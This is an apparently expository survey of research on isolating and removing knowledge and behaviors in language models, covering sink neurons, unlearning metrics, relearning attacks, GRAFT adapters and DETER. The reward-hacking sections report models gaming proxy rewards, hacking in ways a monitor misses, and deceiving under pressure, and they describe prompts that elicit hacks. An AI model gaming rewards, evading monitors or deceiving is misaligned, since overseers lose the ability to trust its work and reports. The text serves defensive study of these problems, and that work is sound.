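### Why facts from a single source collect in the sinks

The shared neurons are trained on every article, so they could store all the facts, but Ghosal and colleagues argue that interference prevents this. Training on an article moves both the shared neurons and that article's sinks toward predicting its facts. Training on any other article then undoes some of this progress in the shared neurons, but a sink loses progress only from the 1 in 80 articles that use it.

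The 2025 paper derives bounds on this effect for a small network in which one text is repeated and only the output weights learn. Leaving out some constants, the support that each group of neurons gives to the right next token is

shared neurons: *ka* − *mb*

sinks: *ka* − *pmb*

Here *k* is the number of times the model trains on the text, *a* is the support gained each time, *m* is the number of training steps on other texts, *b* is the support lost in each of those steps, and *p* is the share of other texts for which the sinks are active. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *k* = 7, *a* = 1, *m* = 6,000, *b* = 0.001 and *p* = 1/80. The shared neurons end up with a support of 1, and the sinks with about 6.9.

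In a second effect, which resembles absorption, the shared neurons have little to learn from a fact that the sinks already predict well. Training on other articles keeps erasing what the shared neurons had already learned. A fact that appears in many articles survives in the shared neurons because those articles reinforce it. The method therefore sorts facts by how widely they occur, without needing labels for which facts are specific to a source.

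The derivation assumes that no other text has the same next token as the repeated text, so it covers only facts that no other text supports. However, Ghosal and colleagues saw signs of the predicted erasure in an experiment on children's stories. Late in training, the loss on repeated stories, measured with the sinks switched off, began to rise, which suggests that the shared neurons first memorized some of the text and then lost it.

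### What the first sinks isolated

The researchers had first tried a stricter design based on gradient routing, in which repeated stories updated only the designated neurons and all other stories updated only the rest. The network learned more slowly than an ordinary one. Deleting the designated neurons did further damage, which grew as training went on. The researchers attribute this damage to co-adaptation. The designated neurons were active while the network trained on other stories, so the remaining neurons came to depend on them.

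This is a fair criticism of the design they tested, but it applies less to SGTM, which switches the designated parameters off for labeled general data. Sinks reduce co-adaptation in a similar way, because each sink is off for most texts.

The story experiment used a model with 344 million parameters, 100 stories repeated 128 times and 20,000 stories that appeared once. An ordinary model reached a loss of almost zero on the repeated stories. With all its sinks switched off, the model with sinks had about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized the stories, so its shared neurons still stored a good deal of them. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. This is useful protection against copying, but the results are still far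 from those of a model never trained on the repeated stories.

The same paper adds to the doubts about tests that use planted secrets. Two of the search methods that Chang and colleagues had compared, Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, did less damage to the model when removing memorized strings of random tokens than when removing memorized stories. Integrated gradients was also much better at removing the random strings. Memorized natural text seems to depend on the same neurons as general language ability, so a method that works on random strings may not work on articles.

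### Removing one Wikipedia article

To test NULLs on single articles, Ghosal and colleagues took factual sentences from Wikipedia and had GPT-5, a language model, turn each one into a fill-in-the-blank question with several plausible wrong answers. They scored the model by its truth ratio:

TR = *P*(right answer)^(1/*n*) / average of *P*(wrong answer)^(1/*n*)

*P* is the probability the model gives to an answer, and *n* is the number of tokens in that answer. Raising *P* to the power 1/*n* keeps an answer from scoring lower just because it is long. If the right answer scores 0.4 and the wrong answers average 0.1, the truth ratio is 4. The researchers count a fact as known when the ratio is above 1.

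Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure in *TOFU* with the wrong answers in the numerator, so a score of 4 here would be 0.25 there. They score a paraphrase of the right answer because training can inflate the probability of the exact wording. They compare it with wrong answers to detect a model that no longer repeats the original sentence but still gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

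Ghosal and colleagues use a model retrained without the target article as their reference. They call a fact shared if it appears in several articles. A fact that appears in only one article is unique if the retrained model gets it wrong and inferred if the model gets it right. For example, a model that knows where a band comes from may correctly guess where its singer was born.

| Type of fact | Articles that contain it | Retrained model | NULLs after switching off the article's sinks |
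|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One | Does not know it | Truth ratio falls sharply |
| Inferred | One | Knows it | Little change |
| Shared | Several | Knows it | Little change |

With the sinks switched off, the model's average truth ratio was close to the retrained model's in all three groups. This match is informative even though the retrained model's own answers define two of the groups, because switching off the sinks could have made the model worse at everything in the article, including inferred facts as well as unique ones.

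Two post-hoc methods were much less selective: gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the target text worse, and a related method called negative preference optimization (NPO). Both damaged facts in similar articles about as fast as facts in the target article. The results with NULLs are unlikely to be due to general weakness, since NULLs averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

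#### What a low truth ratio can hide

Many article-specific facts fell to a truth ratio near 0. A model that has never seen a fact can also score far below 1, the value expected if it favored neither the right answer nor the wrong ones, because a single high-scoring wrong answer can pull the ratio down. For example, if the right answer is an unusual surname that scores 0.02, one wrong answer scores 0.5 and four others score 0.05 each, the wrong answers average 0.14 and the truth ratio is 0.02/0.14, or about 0.14. This is why the retrained model is a better standard than a fixed value.

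The truth ratio also depends on which wording of the right answer the researcher scores. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget 1% of TOFU. They measured the result by forget quality, the base-10 logarithm of the p-value from a statistical test that compares the model's truth ratios with those of a retrained model, where zero is a perfect match. Unlearning improved forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03, although the model could still reproduce original answers word for word. When they scored the original wording instead of paraphrases, forget quality dropped to −31.05.

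The Wikipedia test of NULLs also scores paraphrases, so it could miss an article that the model can still reproduce word for word. Measuring the loss on the article's own text would check for this. Cho and colleagues propose a more thorough measure, which samples answers from both the unlearned and the retrained model and compares the probabilities the two models give to each sample. It requires a retrained model, which the NULLs experiments already have.

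### Removing the Harry Potter books

In their second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens from the web-page collection C4 and the seven Harry Potter books. They grouped the web pages by meaning into 5,000 clusters and treated each cluster as one source and the books as another. The reference was a model of the same size trained only on the web pages. Because those pages may discuss Harry Potter, the reference can stand in for a model not trained on the books, but not for one trained without any information about their characters.

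With the books' sinks off, the model matched the reference in its loss on the text of the books and in its truth ratio on 200 questions. Given the opening words of the first book, about Mr. and Mrs. Dursley of Privet Drive, it wrote about a city council meeting, whereas with the sinks on it wrote about Hogwarts and Dudley.

#### Searching for a prompt that brings the text back

An ordinary prompt may fail to produce text that an unusual one would bring out. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this into a measure. For a passage *y* and the shortest prompt *x** that makes the model output exactly *y*, the adversarial compression ratio is

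ACR = |*y*| / |*x**|

where the bars count tokens. If a 10-token prompt produces a 30-token passage, the ratio is 3. A long enough prompt can make a model output almost anything, but a prompt shorter than the passage can't easily contain all of it, so the model must supply the rest. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore count a passage as memorized when the ratio is above 1.

Their search starts with five random tokens and repeatedly swaps them to make the passage more likely. It then tries again with one token fewer if it succeeded, or five more if it failed. As a check, they ran it on random strings and on news sentences published after the models' training, and never found a prompt shorter than the text. By contrast, Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotations.

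The measure can detect when knowledge has been suppressed rather than removed. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It no longer gave the right answers when asked, but nearly as much Harry Potter text was compressible as before. A separate attack elicited 57% of the answers from the original model and 50% from the unlearned one.

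With the books' sinks off, the NULLs model had compression ratios comparable to the reference model's. However, a failed search does not prove that no short prompt exists, because a better search might find one. The test also checks only for exact wording, so it provides little evidence about whether the model knows the plot.

#### Fine-tuning on part of the books

For the relearning attack, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one part of the books and measured the loss on another. This resembles Deeb and Roger's test, but passages from the same novel share a lot of information. Fine-tuning a model on one chapter about Hogwarts will improve its predictions of the next chapter even if the model was never trained on the books before, so the comparison with the reference is essential.

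The NULLs model and the reference relearned at nearly the same rate, while an ordinary transformer treated with NPO recovered the seemingly removed knowledge within 10 steps. This is the strongest evidence for removal in the NULLs experiments. However, the test used one unusually distinctive source, and a stronger attack might still reveal a difference between the NULLs model and the reference.

### Signs of leakage

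Ghosal and colleagues trained models on a quarter of Wikipedia with sink pools of different sizes, keeping the number of active sinks per article fixed. With a smaller pool, the sinks of different articles overlap more. As the overlap grew, the model learned fewer article-specific facts, and the gap between the model with the article's sinks off and the retrained model widened slightly. The researchers interpret this as knowledge leaking into the shared neurons, as their interference argument predicts.

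The overlap itself could also explain why the gap widens. The test switches an article "off" by activating the sinks of the most similar other article, some of which also belong to the target. With a pool of 8,000, about one of the target's 100 sinks stays on. With a pool of 1,000, ten would. The gap could therefore widen because more of the target's own sinks stay active, even if the shared neurons hold nothing extra. Removing the common sinks from the other article's set before the test would distinguish the two explanations.

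With the overlap ratio held fixed, increasing the number of active sinks from 50 to 250 raised the average truth ratio with the article's own sinks on from about 1 to about 5.8. The score with those sinks off showed no consistent trend. More sinks gave the model more room to store an article's facts without making those facts harder to remove.

Isolation also depends on consistent labels. In the 2025 story experiments, the researchers sometimes gave a repeated story the wrong identifier, which activated a different set of sinks. The method still worked when up to 10% of repetitions were mislabeled, but at 50% it isolated the stories much less well. Real collections contain many copies of the same text under different names. If a news report appears on a dozen other sites and each copy is labeled as a separate source, the model will learn its contents as shared knowledge, and switching off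 the original's sinks will not remove them.

### What "off" leaves switched on

Activating the neighbor's sinks makes practical sense because every training document ran with some sinks on, so the model was never trained to work without any. Roland and colleagues found that a core trained with at least one module always on performed badly alone. In use, NULLs also compares the prompt with every source and activates the sinks of the closest one, so a question about a removed article would activate its neighbor's sinks.

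This choice makes the results harder to interpret as evidence for or against localization. For example, the removed article might be about a footballer and its nearest neighbor about a teammate. If the model can still name the club they both played for, the answer may come from the teammate's sinks, so correct answers about shared facts don't show that the shared neurons store them. The teammate's sinks could also hide leakage by pushing the model so strongly toward the teammate's birthplace that it fails to give the footballer's, even if the shared neurons store it.

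Activating the sinks of an unrelated article would help separate these cases. Switching off every sink, as in the 2025 experiments, would also help, although the model might then fail because it wasn't trained in that state. The 2025 models retained much more memorized text than the NULLs results would suggest, but their training repeated some texts up to 128 times, so the choice of which neurons to leave on is only one possible reason for the difference.

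The relearning attack partly addresses this worry for Harry Potter, since fine-tuning should quickly uncover knowledge that the neighbor's sinks only hide. Ghosal and colleagues did not run the attack on single articles, where the worry is greater. An article usually has much closer neighbors than the Harry Potter books have among web pages. Judging from the size of the training set, an article averages about 760 tokens, so fine-tuning on it would teach the model most of its content directly. A better test would switch off several hundred articles, fine-tune on facts from half of them and measure the truth ratio on the other half, using a model retrained without any of the articles as the reference.

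#### Deleting the sinks for good

In all these tests, the removed source's sinks stayed in the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can prevent anyone from activating them. But if it publishes the parameters, anyone who knows the article's title and the mask function can reactivate the article's sinks without fine-tuning.

Ghosal and colleagues mention permanent deletion, in which the developer sets the parameters of a source's sinks to zero, but they did not test it. Deleting one Wikipedia article this way would cost every other article 1.25 of its 100 sinks on average. After *n* deletions, the share of the pool that is gone is

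1 − (1 − 1/80)ⁿ

which reaches one half at about 55 articles. The sparse sets that let millions of articles fit into 8,000 neurons also limit how many of them a developer can delete without harming the rest. A larger pool would raise the limit, but at 6 million articles it could not come close to allowing for every possible request.

Clustered gradient routing avoids deleting parameters. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) describes grouping the training data by meaning, dividing the parameters into separate blocks and training a small router to choose which block gets the main update from each cluster. Every block contributes to every prediction. To remove a document, the developer applies an existing unlearning method only to that document's block. On the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks, this preserved more of the model's general ability than the same kind of unlearning did without blocks, and forgetting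 was about equally good. The blocks limit the damage from unlearning, but the unlearning method still has to remove the knowledge, and testing whether it does would require a relearning attack.

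## Reward hacking confined to a removable adapter

Developers can also use gradient routing on behaviors, such as reward hacking, which arises in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses arithmetic puzzles in which a computer can check exactly whether an attempt is a hack. Training uses a proxy reward, and the researchers keep a true reward for evaluation only. An attempt is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

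A common remedy for reward hacking is to have a monitor read each attempt and flag hacks, then lower the score of flagged attempts. But a model can avoid the penalty by hacking in ways the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues saw this in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. After training with a penalty, it no longer used the hacks the monitor could detect, but it hacked in other ways on about 26% of attempts. Their paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, introduces an alternative called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), which leaves the score unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which parameters each attempt updates.

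### Two adapters and an unreliable monitor

GRAFT freezes a trained model and adds two adapters, which are small sets of new neurons, to the MLP in every layer. The layer's output becomes

*y* = MLP(*x*) + *g*ᴿ(*x*) + *g*ᶠ(*x*)

where *g*ᴿ is the retain adapter, which stays in the finished model, and *g*ᶠ is the forget adapter, which the developer deletes. The forget adapter contains the designated parameters. The frozen model and the retain adapter are the remaining parameters. In Qwen3-8B, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer, and the two together add about 0.7% to the model's size.

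| Attempt | Adapters switched on | Adapters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| Flagged as a hack | Both | Forget only, with the gradient doubled |
| Anchor task | Retain only | Retain only |

The monitor detects some kinds of hack and always misses others, so undetected hacks update both adapters, just as honest attempts do. The anchor tasks are programming problems that cannot be hacked, and they train the model in the configuration that remains after the removable adapter is deleted.

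The doubling keeps the monitor from effectively penalizing the hacks it flags. Without the doubling, a flagged hack would change only one of the two adapters and get about half as much reinforcement as an unflagged one, so the model would still gain by avoiding detection.

GRAFT also leaves flagged attempts out of the average score that training compares each attempt against. Training usually reinforces an attempt according to how far its score exceeds the average for the same problem. Hacks tend to score well, so including them would raise the average, and the retain adapter would learn to avoid many honest attempts that fell below it.

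The form of the adapters matters too. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) gave weaker localization, and Ward and colleagues explain why with a limiting case. If two adapters can each add any matrix to the same weight matrix *W*, the network uses *W* + Δ₁ + Δ₂, and

∂*L*/∂Δ₁ = ∂*L*/∂Δ₂

Every unflagged attempt then changes both adapters identically, so the retain adapter learns as much from an undetected hack as the forget adapter does. Real low-rank adapters only approximate this case. Adapters made of separate neurons avoid it because each adapter has its own internal activity.

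### The adapter configurations in Qwen3-8B

Before adding the adapters, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the Countdown-Code examples, about 1.2% of which contain hacks. Khalifa and colleagues had found that Qwen3-8B did not learn to hack under reinforcement learning without this step, but with it the hacking rate peaked at 80% to 90%. The fine-tuning changes the parameters that GRAFT later freezes, so deleting an adapter can't undo it. The model with an adapter deleted should therefore be compared with the model as it was just after fine-tuning, which already hacked on 4.7% of attempts.

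| Model | Attempts that contain hacks |
|---|---|
| Primed model, before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% |
| GRAFT trained without anchor tasks, forget adapter deleted | 0.4% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | about 22% |

After deletion, the GRAFT model's puzzle solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the primed model's when hacking was impossible. Deletion therefore removed the hacking without undoing the useful training.

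Deleting one of two adapters removes much of what reinforcement learning taught the model, which could reduce hacking wherever the behavior was stored, so the drop from 38% to 1.6% would not by itself establish localization. The control without routing used the same adapters and had the same one deleted, but its hacking rate was still about 22%. The masks must account for most of the difference.

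Even with that control, hacking might depend on both adapters, each supplying part of what the behavior needs. Deleting either adapter would then stop the hacking, but the developer would unknowingly keep the part stored in the other. To check this, the researchers also ran the model with only the forget adapter on. By the end of training, the forget adapter produced the hacking on its own. Together with the low rate of hacking when only the retain adapter is on, this is good evidence that the forget adapter controls the behavior. It doesn't show whether the retain adapter stores a tendency to hack that it doesn't express.

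The forget adapter also had some influence beyond the puzzles. On a set of programming problems that the researchers modified to allow hacking, the model hacked on 39.6% of attempts with both adapters on and 9.9% after the forget adapter was deleted, compared with 11.5% for the primed model. It mostly used a method that had been impossible in the puzzles. But the effect depended on the problems having a format similar to the training tasks. In four of five variants that looked less like those tasks, the hacking rate with both adapters on was within about 2 points of the primed model's, and deleting the forget adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points, evidently because it held some useful learning.

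### A prompt that asks for hacks

The largest experiment used Qwen3-32B and supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The training data were records of stronger models working on multi-step programming tasks. Half of the records contained hacks, and the researchers labeled only a fifth of those. Training on the labeled hacks updated only the forget adapter, while training on nearly all the other records, about 44% of which contained hacks, updated both adapters.

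The researchers then tested each model on 99 new tasks that allowed hacking. Without special instructions, most models hacked on fewer than about 5% of the tasks, so the test barely distinguished them. The researchers therefore added a prompt telling the model to find a way to pass without doing the intended work.

With this prompt, the GRAFT model hacked on none of the 99 tasks. The untrained Qwen3-32B and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked on about 30%, and the control without routing hacked on about 80%. The GRAFT model solved as many tasks without hacking as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

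The difference between 0 and roughly 30 hacked tasks is too large to be explained by the choice of tasks. If the 99 tasks were a random sample, a model with a true hacking rate above about 3% would probably have hacked at least one. But each model made only one attempt per task with this prompt, and each method had only one training run, so it is unknown how much the result would vary between training runs.

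### Below the never-trained reference

The perfectly filtered model is the never-trained reference here, because it learned from the same kind of records with every hack removed. If GRAFT had only confined what the model learned from the hacking records to one adapter, deleting that adapter should have left a model that, like the filtered one, hacks about 30% of the time when told to. The actual rate was 0%, which is good for a developer who wants fewer hacks, but localization alone doesn't predict it. Training must also have changed how the remaining parameters respond to the prompt. Learning from honest solutions isn't enough to explain that change, because the filtered model learned from them too.

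One plausible explanation is that the retain adapter overcorrects. During training, the forget adapter makes the model more likely to hack. More than half of the unlabeled records are honest, so the retain adapter has to counteract that effect to predict them well. Its correction remains after the forget adapter is deleted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frozen model's log odds of hacking are −0.85, a probability of 30%. The forget adapter adds 4 and the retain adapter subtracts 3, so the probability with both is 54%. Without the forget adapter, the log odds are −3.85 and the probability is 2%. If this explanation is right, the retain adapter is suppressing a tendency that the frozen model still has.

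The Qwen3-8B results only partly fit this explanation. On the puzzles, the rate after deletion was also below the reference, and it was lower still without anchor tasks, so the anchor tasks did not cause the drop. But on the modified programming problems, deletion returned the rate to about the primed model's level, as localization would predict. The same happened on HumanEval, another programming test, where the rates were 1.2% and 1.4%. Any overcorrection may therefore be tied to the tasks used in training.

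The 32B model may also have learned to ignore this kind of instruction. The prompt told it not to solve the tasks in the normal way, but it always tried to. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a model that won't hack on request is failing to follow its user's instructions, which may be undesirable.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, show that a low rate of unwanted behavior can mask such a side effect. They trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to give the same answers under pressure to deceive as it would give without that pressure. Deception fell from 66.6% to 0.7%, but the model had partly stopped responding to its instructions. It kept 2 of 30 harmless secrets, compared with 27 before training, and its compliance with ordinary instructions fell from 94.2% to 74.8%. The GRAFT model could be tested for the same problem by putting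 unusual but harmless instructions where the hacking prompt normally goes.

### Why undetected hacks did not spread

Ward and colleagues propose three reasons why the hacks that the monitor missed taught the retain adapter so little.

The first, preempted exploration, applies only to reinforcement learning. A model that already earns a full score with detectable hacks gains little from discovering others, so it produces few undetected ones. This happened in Qwen3-8B, where the undetectable kinds never became common. That experiment is therefore weak evidence about leakage from unlabeled hacks. The 32B experiment is a better test because its fixed training set contained many of them.

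Inoculation is a second possibility. Once the forget adapter predicts an undetected hack well, the retain adapter has little left to learn from it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied this effect separately in *Inoculation Adapters*. They trained one adapter on an unwanted trait, froze it, attached it while a second adapter learned from mixed data, and then removed it. The second adapter picked up much less of the trait. A frozen adapter with random weights gave almost no protection, and one trained on an unrelated trait gave only some, so the effect depends mainly on what the frozen adapter has learned. They suggest that the unrelated adapter may have given some protection because the model tied its traits to the adapter's presence, which would be suppression.

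GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter in the 32B experiment, so inoculation by a fixed adapter is probably not the full explanation. Ward and colleagues' remaining candidate is absorption, by which they mean only that the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update because it already has features related to hacking. Cloud and colleagues used the term more broadly, to include inoculation. The evidence for absorption in the narrower sense is weak. In exploratory experiments on small models, gradient sizes did not differ clearly between the two adapters, unlike those Shilov and colleagues measured with Spanish text.

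Inoculation and absorption both require the forget adapter to learn something from detected hacks that also applies to undetected ones, which doesn't always happen. The researchers trained a model with 135 million parameters in six simple environments, and GRAFT sharply reduced hacking in all of them. But when they swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in one environment, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time. So a monitor's usefulness for routing depends on which hacks it catches as well as how many.

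### What a relearning test for hacking would need

Ward and colleagues did not run a relearning attack on any GRAFT model. Their strongest test is the hacking prompt, which covers a single context. They also used this prompt to generate the hacking records in the training data, although they removed it from the records before training. The forget adapter may therefore have specialized in the kind of hacking this prompt brings out, and other prompts might produce higher hacking rates.

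Testing a model in only one context can miss misalignment that appears in another, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and computer code with hidden security flaws. Training on such code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Even when 90% of the mixture was flawed code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but 25% were when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code. Riché and colleagues looked for such triggers in their own models with an automated auditor, which held many conversations and collected the prompts that caused the most harm. It found no triggers that were absent from the original model. They call this weak evidence, but the search was broader than a test with a single prompt.

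Prompts cannot replace fine-tuning as a test, because fine-tuning might quickly undo an overcorrection that persists under every prompt. But the fine-tuning test for hacking has to differ from the one for knowledge. If a model never learned a body of knowledge, an attacker must supply it through a lot of text. Hacking mostly combines skills that a capable programming model already has, and the untrained Qwen3-32B hacks on 30% of tasks when told to. A few examples may be enough to make any such model hack, so rapid relearning alone would not show that GRAFT had failed.

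Tang and Khanna's preferred method lowered the rate of flagged deception in QwQ-32B from 71.1% to 2.9%. They then attacked the treated model by fine-tuning it on ten examples of deception, taken from questions outside the training data, and the rate rose to 71.8% on further questions. As a control, they fine-tuned the original model on ten examples and tested it only on questions where it had not deceived before. It deceived on 44% of them. The treated model's higher rate suggests that the old behavior was still stored. However, deception was probably harder to induce on the control's questions, because the original model had resisted the pressure to deceive on them. Scoring the treated model on the same questions would make the comparison fairer.

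The starting rates also have to match. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, compared chess models that had learned to respond to check and then lost the skill with models that had never trained on such responses. From the same starting performance, the never-trained models needed 5 to 20 times as much data to reach the target. A GRAFT model that starts at 0% can't be compared this way with a filtered model that starts at 30%, because the filtered model is already partway to the target.

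Reinforcement learning would make the mismatch worse, since it can only reinforce hacks that the model produces. The Qwen3-8B experiment used 16 attempts per problem. If attempts are independent, a model that hacks 1.6% of the time produces at least one hack on about 23% of problems, and one that hacks 4.7% of the time does so on about 54%. The model with the lower rate could relearn to hack more slowly just because it has fewer hacks to learn from.

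A better attack would fine-tune every model on the same small set of hacking examples, with no monitor and no routing, and measure hacking on new tasks every few steps. The reference for Qwen3-8B would be the same primed model, trained on unhackable puzzles until it solves as many as the GRAFT model. The researchers should start counting each model's steps when its hacking rate passes a common level, such as 10%, and the experiment would need several training runs. They should also report how many steps each model took to reach that level, because an overcorrection would show up in that number.

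If the GRAFT model then relearned faster than the reference, it had probably kept some of what it learned about hacking. Slower relearning would be harder to interpret. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned a hierarchy of rules and then stopped using some of them after fine-tuning. While those rules were suppressed but not yet lost, the network relearned most of them much faster than a new network learned them. It took longer than the new network to learn the rules at the lowest level, because training first had to undo the suppression.

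## Slow relearning in a model with nothing localized

A network can also relearn a subject slowly because its training made that subject hard to learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, deliberately trained language models this way, without designating any parameters for the unwanted knowledge or deleting any. Their largest model still needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning as a model trained on filtered data to reach the attack's target, so slow relearning doesn't prove localization.

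### Training against medicine during pretraining

The target was medicine, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Glarou and Jaggi used a classifier to rank the documents in a collection of educational web pages by medical content, then removed the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the tokens were gone. This deliberately large cut removed 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents it removed were not medical.

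They pretrained on the rest in the usual way, with one addition. After every 50 steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent, which raises the loss, on the most clearly medical of the removed documents. Leaving out the details of the optimizer, the two kinds of update are

ordinary step: *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(general text)

suppression step: *θ* ← *θ* + *cη*∇*L*(medical text)

Here *θ* is all the model's parameters, *η* is the learning rate and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. The extra steps add about 2% to the compute used in pretraining, and the ordinary steps between them help preserve general ability.

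For the attack, the researchers fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until its loss on other PubMed papers fell to that of a model pretrained on the unfiltered collection. For each model, they searched for the learning rate that reached this loss fastest. The table shows how many PubMed tokens each model needed, in millions. Token filtering hides individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. The RMU models are filtered models that the researchers treated with RMU after pretraining.

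| Model size | Filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1× |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1× |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5× |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4× |

Retained knowledge declined only slightly on ordinary text but more in biology. The DETER models' loss on general web pages was 0.01 to 0.04 nats higher than the unfiltered model's, while filtering alone lowered it by 0.02 to 0.03. In the largest model, the loss on correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.59 nats per token, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

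The advantage over filtering grew with size, and larger models needed more fine-tuning for the same sacrifice in general loss. But the pretraining data grew about ninefold across the series while the attack on DETER grew only about fivefold, so the attack shrank from roughly 0.017% to 0.010% of pretraining, though not steadily. Each model comes from a single pretraining run, and the largest used a lower strength (*c* = 3 instead of 5), so the exact trend is uncertain.

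### What the factor of 20 measures

An attack step used about 41,000 tokens, so the largest filtered model reached the target in two or three steps and the DETER model in about 51. The ratio is about 26 if the filtered model took two steps and 17 if it took three. The difference is large either way, but the figure of 20 is only a rough estimate.

The target was also easy to reach. When the filtered 521M model matched the unfiltered model on PubMed papers, its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was 1.54 nats higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.37 nats higher before the attack. It had therefore crossed the threshold without getting better at the questions. Most likely it had learned how research papers are written, which the unfiltered model had little chance to learn because it was trained on web pages. When the DETER model crossed the same threshold, its loss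 on the questions was 2.32 nats above the unfiltered model's, about the same as with token filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest models (1,030M parameters) well past this point, to 16 million tokens. The DETER model's PubMed loss stayed above the filtered model's throughout. The DETER model also remained worse than the filtered model on medical questions, although token filtering matched DETER by the end.

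A high starting loss does not by itself make relearning slow, though it could have contributed to DETER's slow relearning. Before the attack, the largest DETER model's PubMed loss was 8.04 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 for filtering. RMU put a model of the same size 4.05 nats above the unfiltered one, and the attack undid that in 0.15 million tokens. In another experiment, with 224M models, sharing the optimizer's running averages of past gradients between the ordinary and suppression steps raised the starting gap from 8 nats to 25. The model still relearned faster, needing 2.5 times as many tokens as filtering instead of 3.4.

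Timing seems to matter more. At 521M, gradient ascent on the same medical documents after pretraining increased the tokens needed to relearn by only 6%, though it also raised the PubMed loss much less. Glarou and Jaggi don't know why suppression during pretraining works so much better. They suggest examining whether the models differ in how much medical knowledge is left or in how they organize medical and general knowledge.

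### Four explanations for slow relearning

Relearning tests are lopsided. If a network relearns a subject faster than a never-trained reference of equal general ability, from the same starting performance, the most likely reason is that some of the knowledge was still there. Slow relearning has at least four possible explanations:

- **Localization.** The network learned the subject, but stored it in parameters that someone has since deleted.
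- **Absence.** No part of the network ever learned it.
- **General damage.** The network has become slow to learn anything.
- **Active resistance.** Training has made this particular subject harder to learn than it would be for a network that had never encountered it.

Four controls are enough to separate the six possible pairs.

| Explanations to separate | Control | Result that distinguishes them |
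|---|---|---|
| Localization and absence | Test the network before deleting the designated parameters | It has the ability only if the knowledge was localized |
| Localization and general damage | Fine-tune the network and the reference on an unrelated new subject | Only a damaged network is slower than the reference |
| Localization and active resistance | Fine-tune a never-trained reference on the target subject | Only a resistant network is slower than the reference |
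| Absence and general damage | Add a second reference, weakened to the same general ability | A damaged network is slower than the full reference but similar to the weakened one |
| Absence and active resistance | Fine-tune a never-trained reference on the target subject | Only a resistant network is slower than the reference |
| General damage and active resistance | Fine-tune the network and the reference on an unrelated new subject | A damaged network is slow on both subjects, a resistant one only on the target |

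The first row matters for the Wikipedia experiment because the SGTM model there had learned little biology even before ablation. Much of its slow relearning may therefore reflect biology that no part of the network learned, and the attack can't distinguish this from biology that went into the designated parameters. The undertrained filtered models in that experiment were the weakened reference in the fourth row.

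The filtered model is close to a reference model that was never trained on the subject, and DETER relearns the subject much more slowly than the filtered model, so the absence of knowledge alone can't explain the result. The small rise in general loss is evidence against serious general damage, but it isn't conclusive, because two networks can predict ordinary text equally well and still differ in how fast they learn something new. Glarou and Jaggi did not report how quickly their models learn an unrelated subject, such as law. Active resistance is the best explanation so far, and measuring that speed would test it directly.

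Some localization methods could produce resistance to relearning as a side effect. The first gradient-routing experiments on stories used negative masks, which applied a form of gradient ascent to the parameters that survive ablation, much as DETER does to the whole network. SGTM sets those gradients to zero, so it should be less prone to this problem.

Resistance can also hide leftover knowledge. Suppose the reference needs 100 million tokens to learn virology. A leaky network that still stores part of the subject might need only 50 million, but if it also learns half as efficiently from each token, it will need 100 million too. The attack would then give the same result for both networks. RepNoise resisted weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, so it is worth searching a wider range of attack settings. Probes could also help, because they don't depend on how easily the network itself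 learns.

### How long filtered models hold out

Filtering is the usual reference for localization, so it matters how well filtered models resist fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* describes what was then the longest attack on such models. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They then fine-tuned the models for two epochs on 24,453 papers, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total.

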